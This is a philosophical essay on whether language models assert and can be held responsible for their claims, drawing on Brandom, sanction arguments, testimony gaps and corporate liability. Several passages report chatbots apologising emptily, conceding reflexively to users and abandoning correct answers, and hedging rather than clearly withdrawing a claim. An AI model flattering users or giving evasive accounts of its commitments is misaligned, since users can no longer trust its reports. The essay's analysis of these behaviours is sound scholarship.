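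A separate program can instead track which claims still stand. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each remark in a conversation into an update to a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still holds. When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links and flags every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims. In one scenario, a team chooses editing software based on several assumptions, including that its documents will stay short. When one of the assumptions fails, the program flags that choice but not an unrelated decision about access rights.

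He and colleagues tested the map on long streams of facts in which later entries replaced more than a third of the earlier ones. When the updates were structured, accuracy on the simpler questions rose from 46–95 per cent, depending on the model, to 94–98 per cent. This suggests that many errors come from losing track of which facts are still current. It also means that the program, not the language model, does the job that Jill does.

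### One answer read as a set of commitments

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied Brandom's account to one conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read Claude's short answer as four commitments: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", these companions also carry risks such as psychological dependency, and governments should therefore regulate them rather than ban them.

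Muhammad then challenged the answer twice, first asking Claude to reconsider in a prompt that used harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, adding that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies exploit lonely people for profit, the appeal to free choice can't support the conclusion as it did before, and Claude neither revised that appeal nor explained why the comparison with social media still held.

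In the second probe, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that this would conflict with its earlier claims, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a reasonable speaker would revise her view but did not revise its own.

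That verdict may be too harsh on the second reply. A companion could give real comfort tonight and still leave its user more isolated after a year, as alcohol does for some people, so the studies don't necessarily make the original claim false. They do weaken it as a reason against a ban, as Claude acknowledged. The user also stipulated the evidence without producing any, so a conditional answer was sensible. A model that dropped its view at once would look like the ones that gave in to the false claims Shapira and colleagues used. Muhammad replies that Claude avoided saying which of its claims it still stood by, because it treated the evidence as hypothetical throughout, and that this is the problem rather than caution itself.

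One conversation can show that a reader can track a model's commitments in practice, and that a model can acknowledge a conflict without clearly withdrawing anything, but not how often this happens or whether another model, or the same model on another day, would do better. Muhammad acknowledges that many people would hedge in the same way. The conversation also ended before Claude was asked the obvious next question, whether it still claimed that AI companions give genuine comfort. Refusing to answer would have been better evidence of evasion than hedging was.

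### Apologies

Chatbots often apologise when they give up a claim. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that these apologies are empty. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that an answer it had given the other day had cost the user $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and then asked what the topic had been, so it had apologised for a claim it could not identify.

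Magnus and colleagues argue that someone who apologises seriously accepts fault and commits to doing better. They hold that this takes beliefs about oneself, intentions and the ability to change one's future conduct on purpose, and that chatbots have none of these. They also point out that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is unjustified.

They consider the reply that users could treat the apology as a useful pretence. Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions can be worthwhile, because a user may learn from its output when the train leaves, but pretending that it apologises usually teaches the user only about the pretence. They allow that users could learn something from its apologies if it apologised more for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had been right.

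Part of the charge can be tested. A model would provide evidence against it by apologising for real errors but not imagined ones, naming the claim it was withdrawing, and then making that error less often. Lee's results for OLMo-2 instead support the charge. On the general-knowledge questions, it opened 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on pushback, which often records only whether a model changed its answer and so can't distinguish a model that keeps its answer without apologising from one that apologises but keeps it anyway.

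Magnus and colleagues say that even if a chatbot behaved better after apologising, this would not show that the apology had expressed a decision to change, so better behaviour would answer only part of their argument. To answer the rest, a defender of chatbot apologies would have to show that chatbots have the right kind of beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers think that chatbots do have such beliefs, at least in part.

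### How long a correction lasts

If a colleague corrects the woman who gave the wrong train time, he expects her to give the right one tomorrow. A correction to a chatbot stays in its context for the rest of the conversation, but Tayal and colleagues note that this kind of feedback doesn't change the model itself for future tasks. The chatbot may give the wrong time again in a new conversation.

Memory features save some information as notes and show them to the model later. Tayal and colleagues describe systems that store past feedback word for word, and others that distil it into general rules or reusable skills. A stored correction can then affect later answers without any change to the weights. Magnus and colleagues observe that some versions of chatbots lack the feature and that people can turn it off for privacy, so users may not know whether past corrections are affecting the answers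 they get.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced how errors spread through conversations with models that have long-term memory. Errors persisted over several turns, usually more through memory updates than through the conversation itself. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing the conversation alone, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining error. A user who corrects a reply but not the saved memory may therefore see the mistake again.

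Notes can also omit the uncertainty in a claim, for example by turning "probably the board" into "the board", so that the model works from a firmer claim than anyone made. When Lin and colleagues had a model summarise conversations that contained an unresolved ambiguity, 62.5 per cent of the summaries presented it as settled. Replacing the full conversation with a summary raised the success rate from 43.2 to 48.7 per cent, but also left more traces of abandoned assumptions in the final work.

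Later training can make a correction last by changing the model's weights, which affects every later conversation. But the experiments with written critiques don't show that training will preserve one user's correction of one claim. Someone also has to check corrections before developers train on them, because some users correct answers that were right, and the model would learn their mistakes. To find out whether a correction lasted, a developer could ask the trained model about the claim in a new conversation, along with something that follows from it. If the correction was to a train's departure time, for example, the developer could also ask whether a passenger who arrives at half past six will still catch the train.

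## Whether a language model can be held responsible at all

A system can be lastingly corrected without being held responsible. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) describe a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its readings improve in response to criticism, but nobody would say that people had held it responsible for the earlier ones. They argue that fine-tuned language models are like the thermometer in this respect. If they are right, even the most careful critique does not hold a model responsible, because the model cannot be responsible.

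### Is training a sanction?

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. The first is that an entity's outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that the entity is there to produce true or informative sentences. A model trained only to predict text fails this, but one fine-tuned for correctness may pass. The other requirement concerns sanctions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain the reasoning behind it, which runs as follows:

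1. An entity can assert only if those it deals with can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion.
2. They can sanction it only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
3. Losing credibility is not bad for a language model, because a language model has no interests.
4. So a language model cannot assert.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and that training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to this, since people's assessments shape how it behaves. But they deny that the training is a sanction. They write of two early chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, that when people mark down the outputs and feed this back, "there is no sense in which this is bad for the systems" (quoted in Löhr, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*).

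Arai and Tsugawa, who count negative preference feedback as a sanction, must therefore reject one of the premises. More detailed feedback would not help their case, because marking a sentence or explaining a mistake gives the model no interests it didn't already have.

Whether anything can be bad for a model depends on whether it has interests. Butlin and Viebahn don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. Giving a model a low reward doesn't show that it is conscious or that it cares about anything. The algorithm makes some tokens less probable, and nothing in that description is bad for anyone. Software agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, are a harder case. An agent that needs a user's approval at every step will get less done once the user stops believing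 its reports. If it cares about finishing the task, losing credibility is bad for it. But it may only act as if it cares, and even if it does care, the harm would come from the user's distrust and not from the training.

The requirement that a sanction be bad for the speaker is also open to question, because a sanction can take away a right or a power, and losing one need not hurt. Brandom's villager who loses her right to attend the festival has been sanctioned even if she never wanted to go. Weiner (2020), in *A credibility backed norm for testimony*, proposes something similar for speech. If a speaker gives false or unjustified testimony, it becomes appropriate for her to lose some credibility, which Weiner treats as losing the power to get people to believe things by telling them.

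Butlin and Viebahn could reasonably answer that people also lose confidence in a faulty thermometer without sanctioning it. If every loss of confidence were a sanction, people could sanction anything they rely on. To be open to sanction, a speaker must have more to lose than others' confidence in her reliability, such as the right to have others repeat her claims and refer questions to her.

A change to the weights is not a sanction on either view. According to Butlin and Viebahn, it isn't bad for anybody. On Brandom's and Weiner's accounts, a sanction would have to change what others are entitled to accept on the model's word, but a change to the weights alters what the model is likely to say. A hospital that forbids its doctors to rely on a chatbot's drug doses without a second source comes closer to sanctioning it than the developer does by retraining it.

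### Remorse, punishment and the testimony gap

Philosophers of technology use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. The machine isn't a moral agent, and the people behind it could neither predict nor control what it did. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that whoever accepts this about harm must accept something similar about claims:

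1. Making a claim is an action, in which the speaker takes responsibility for justifying the claim to others.
2. Only a moral agent can take on such a responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot make claims, and what they produce is not testimony.

They take their account of claims from Brandom. One of their examples is military software that only lists targets, which people then routinely attack. The software kills nobody, but its list amounts to a claim that these are targets, and there may be no person who can take responsibility for that claim.

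Sparrow and Flenady deny that machines are moral agents because, they argue, we can hold something morally responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse and deserving punishment. People tell remorse from irritation at being caught by looking at a wrongdoer's face and listening to her tone of voice. A machine that looks like a filing cabinet has neither, so they think talk of its remorse has no clear meaning. They acknowledge that this is controversial, but say their argument also works for anyone who denies that machines are moral agents for other reasons.

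That still leaves the claim that only moral agents can answer for what they say. When the woman in the office relies on a misprinted timetable, her colleagues expect her to take back the time and warn anyone she told. She owes them a reason or a retraction, but they don't expect remorse, and punishing her would be absurd. Sparrow and Flenady point out that people respond to bad claims in many ways, including criticism, shame, exclusion from later discussions and, for professional malpractice, formal punishment. But excluding someone from a discussion requires neither remorse nor suffering. Remorse is appropriate when a claim wrongs somebody, as when a doctor invents a dose for a frightened patient. A machine that isn't a moral agent can't answer for that wrong, but that doesn't rule out requiring it to give grounds for the dose.

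Owing someone a reason may already be a moral relation, or it may only be an obligation within a game. A chess player who touches a piece has to move it because the rules of chess require it, not because morality does. If giving reasons is a game in Brandom's sense, its obligations could be of the same kind.

Brandom also ties claims to conduct. In an example that Sparrow and Flenady repeat, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't understand what she has said, because she isn't about to pick up her favourite toy and run. Sparrow and Flenady say that ChatGPT can likewise report that red things are coloured, but can't stop at a red light. This objection has less force against agents, because an agent that reports a damaged file can then restore the backup, so that its actions fit its words. We still wouldn't know whom to blame if the backup was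 damaged too.

Their conclusion that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it also needs some qualification. They accept Brandom's account of a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together, but she can't treat the squawk as a claim and refer questions about it to the parrot. A reliable model's answer can be good evidence in the same way. But if someone repeats the answer and is challenged, "the machine said so" is an excuse rather than a justification unless she can also give reasons for trusting the machine.

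### Conforming to norms and taking part in them

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) suggests that language models do not take part in norms as speakers do. A program that writes "there is a tiger" under pictures of tigers conforms to a norm. A speaker who takes part in the norm can also offer it as a reason, ask others for their reasons, and argue. If a friend objects that tigers have stripes and this animal has spots, the speaker can look again, or ask "Says who?" and dispute the norm itself.

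According to Schlangen, a sufficiently accurate program could do without arguing only if there were a single correct set of norms, already present in the training data. Hardly anyone could supply such a set for the word "weed". In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although biologists class them as fruit. If an annotator marks "A tomato is a fruit" as false, the model can't object during training, whereas a pupil could cite her biology book. This is a fault in the feedback and doesn't prove that the model couldn't take part in an argument if someone let it, since in conversation a model can readily give the biologist's reason.

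Schlangen (2022) allowed that a system could get some way towards meaningful language if it kept a coherent set of norms, explained itself by them and reacted to corrections. But in a later keynote, Schlangen (2025) argues that assertion requires personhood, that language models are not persons, and that chatbots therefore produce only "loose talk". Schlangen also sets out an opposing argument from the same premise, in which language models do assert and are therefore persons. Anyone who thinks it obvious that models assert and that they are not persons will reject the premise that assertion requires personhood.

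Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, compares a model's training with the way children learn to speak. Adults correct small children constantly, and Schlangen cites a study in which about half of what children between one and one and a half tried to say led to some repair of the misunderstanding. For Sambrotta, an adult who corrects a child does more than classify an utterance, because the adult also treats the child as having made a commitment she is answerable for, so that she can be challenged and has to adjust. Training on human feedback also corrects, but Sambrotta holds that it falls short of this because the norms a model acquires remain statistical norms about which words tend to follow which.

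That describes the prediction of text better than the training that comes after it. Training that rewards supported claims penalises a false sentence however common its wording is, so the standard is support rather than frequency. Sambrotta could say that the model still acquires only a disposition to write supported sentences. But a child also receives a finite number of corrections, and by Brandom's gerrymandering argument they fit any number of rules. On his account, she is bound by the right rule because other people treat her as bound by it and she accepts their authority to judge. If he is right, the difference between her and the model must lie in how people treat each of them and whether each recognises anyone's authority, rather than in how she learned.

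Fenoglio says this outright, treating standing as a position in a practice where participants assess one another. On this view, an output that nobody reads has no standing, and one that a reader rejects has standing only as a rejected move. When models that interact with each other settle on a shared convention, it becomes a norm only if people take it up at some stage. Greater capability doesn't change this, though it makes it easier to forget.

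Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a position of this kind. This is a large concession, because a model would occupy much of the position Fenoglio describes if people seriously challenged its claims, accepted its good defences, and limited what it could say on its own authority after bad ones. The model would also have to assess others in return. Models already do some of this when they criticise each other's answers in training, though Fenoglio would presumably think that those verdicts, like the conventions, still depend on people to take them up.

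### Systematic errors and first words

Miller (2023) argues in *Holding Large Language Models to Account* that if language models can make real contributions to science, then they genuinely use language, can be systematically wrong, and can be held responsible for their errors. Such models would therefore meet the criteria for scientific authorship. In 2023 one could doubt whether models made such contributions, but that doubt is out of date.

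Showing that a language model can be held responsible is harder than showing that it can make errors. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is systematically wrong, and its owner simply adjusts it. When a model keeps misapplying a theorem, a critic can dispute its claim by pointing out which condition it ignored, and the model may then check the same condition when it uses another theorem. But an author may also have to answer questions about a paper years later and, if necessary, withdraw it. A model's ability to make errors doesn't ensure that anyone will be available to do this.

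Williams and Bayne think the question needs an answer other than yes or no. Their example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day. Her answer looks like an assertion, but she may only partly understand the word, and she doesn't protect her reputation for accuracy as adults do. They call this proto-assertion, meaning that the speaker has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them in a weak form.

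Williams and Bayne place chatbots, like toddlers, partway to full assertion, but with different strengths. Chatbots can defend and explain what they say far better than toddlers can, and their behaviour largely fits the norms of assertion. There is also some evidence that they have states that resemble beliefs. Researchers found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true, and shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true. Williams and Bayne still think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion.

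Losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense, as Williams and Bayne observe, but toddlers do learn when an adult says "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". We would expect the same of any proto-asserter, so if a chatbot is sensitive to people's assessments but has nothing to lose by them, the sanction argument doesn't rule out that it is one. Butlin and Viebahn could accept this and still say that neither toddlers nor chatbots assert.

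The category of proto-asserters might seem too broad, because the thermometer with the button is also sensitive to assessment. Williams and Bayne answer that the thermometer can't defend or explain its readings, or switch from reporting to joking or asking. If someone gave it those abilities, they say, it would be less obvious that it wasn't a proto-asserter. Some philosophers reject the idea of degrees altogether, since a person has either promised or not. Sambrotta objects that models respond to a different kind of norm, rather than partly grasping the norms of inference.

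The analogy with a toddler has another weakness. Adults hold a toddler to her words partly to bring her up. In a few years she will be able to answer for what she says, and treating her as a speaker helps her learn to do so. Training a model on corrections may produce a better model, but it isn't obvious that the model that made the mistake has grown into the better one.

### Whom does the annotator correct?

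When a teacher writes "argon, not carbon dioxide" in the margin of an exercise book, the correction goes back to the pupil who wrote the sentence. She remembers writing it, she can protest that she copied it from the textbook, and the teacher will expect her to get it right next week.

Wu and colleagues' annotators also marked sentences as false, but nobody showed the marks to the model that had written those sentences, and the penalties applied to new sentences later in training. It is therefore unclear who was being taught.

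The weights are the obvious candidate for what to hold responsible, since they persist between conversations and training changes them. But one set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once. It may produce the claim that the train leaves at six in one conversation and at seven in another, while generating a liar's dialogue for a novelist in a third. A scorekeeper who put all of this on a single list would soon find most of the claims contradicted. Training also replaces the old weights with new ones. People change when they learn, too, so this alone needn't mean that the speaker has gone. However, a developer can keep both versions of a model and run them side by side, whereas a person can't exist alongside their earlier self.

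Users mostly think they are talking to the assistant, a character with its own name and manner. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that conversations with chatbots are a form of make-believe. The program is a prop, like a cardboard box used as a pretend fire engine, and the assertions belong to a fictional character. This view resolves the novelist's case, because the liar and the assistant are different characters. It also fits the practice of telling annotators to judge "the assistant's answer". But it doesn't account for responsibility for real harm. If the assistant gives a wrong dose, the patient needs someone outside the fiction to answer for it. Williams and Bayne object that the view also leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, since the chatbot is only a better prop.

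A single conversation comes closest to the addressee Wanderer has in mind, since the model can defend or withdraw its claim there and a listener like Jill can keep score until the end. But annotators usually read the transcript after the conversation is over, when they can't ask the model to reply. In Klissarov and colleagues' training, a teacher model objects during the conversation, while the model being trained can still respond.

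The problem gets worse with agents. An agent on a long job may hand its work and a summary to a new copy, or start several copies that work in parallel. Suppose one copy promises to recheck some figures on Friday, but by then another copy is working from its notes. Neither copy seems to be bound by the promise the way a person would be.

A language model may not need a lasting self to be held responsible. A civil servant's letter still binds her ministry after she retires, because the file survives and her successor takes it over. A developer could likewise attach commitments to a role or an account and require every later copy of the model to honour them or openly withdraw them. This would depend on reliable records, and current memory features can preserve errors and drop qualifications. For now, a person would also have to make sure that the next copy consulted the records.

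### What a company can answer for

Annotators who mark a language model's output are informing not the model but the developer, who wrote the labelling rules and decides what to do with the results. Schlangen concludes that organisations which deploy such systems must take on the systems' "commitments", since the systems can't suffer the consequences of breaking them.

Some philosophers go further and say that the organisation is the speaker. Philip Nickel, an early defender of this view, compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. The request she makes is her father's. Williams and Bayne reply that the father knows what he wants said, whereas nobody at a chatbot company has considered, for example, whether a particular user's train leaves at six. The comparison works better for a police department that uses a program to issue traffic fines and endorses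 every fine the program issues.

Löhr argues that a company can be responsible for a product without being responsible for every claim it makes. In one example, a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa keeps learning from its owner after the sale. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six but comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device still has to learn. In Löhr's view, Amazon would be responsible for a faulty device or for racist remarks, but not for this failure or for Alexa wrongly saying that the sun is shining.

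Löhr calls the result a speech act responsibility gap. It differs from the gap after a self-driving car crash, because here the responsibility is owed to a particular person. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday, you owe it to them to have a good reason for saying so, while a stranger normally has no complaint if you are wrong. If a chatbot tells your friend the same thing, they still look for someone who owes them that reason, but there may be nobody who does.

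The oven example depends heavily on the company having sold the device as unfinished. Corrections in an ordinary chat don't change the model's weights, so a developer usually can't blame the model's errors on what the user taught it. A company also doesn't have to foresee each error to answer for it. An airline, for example, can promise to honour every fare on its website, including the mistaken ones. Sparrow and Flenady describe a comparable arrangement for machines, in which a qualified person vouches for a system and the community judges whether she was right to vouch for it. Because the community can change its mind later, they say this only covers up the testimony gap. They also warn against holding people to claims they never endorsed and couldn't check.

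Compensation would still not give the user everything a speaker owes. Marsili divides commitment into liability for a false claim and the duty to defend the claim when challenged. When an assistant makes the claim, these two parts are separated. The company can pay for the spoiled dinner, but it may have nobody who can explain why the assistant gave a particular answer. The assistant can offer grounds for the answer or retract it, but it can't pay, and in a new conversation it may have no record of the matter. A person who makes a claim bears both responsibilities, as does a person who copies the assistant's answer into a report and signs it.

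Löhr thinks that either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no language for what they do, or we should broaden our notion of responsibility until it covers them. Löhr prefers the second option. The first is less of a problem than this suggests, because philosophers have already proposed several descriptions of what chatbots do. These include make-believe, proto-assertion and Sambrotta's "degenerate speech act", which has the form of an assertion but no agent who could take on the commitment.

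Whether it is wise to broaden the notion of responsibility to include language models depends on which duties it would cover. Users could demand that a chatbot justify its claims and withdraw those it can't support, and developers could train it to do both. Critiques that the model can answer would be useful for this training, as would teachers that sometimes object to right answers. But if the broader notion also let a company tell a customer that the chatbot alone was to blame for a false claim, the customer could no longer get compensation from the company, the only party able to pay.
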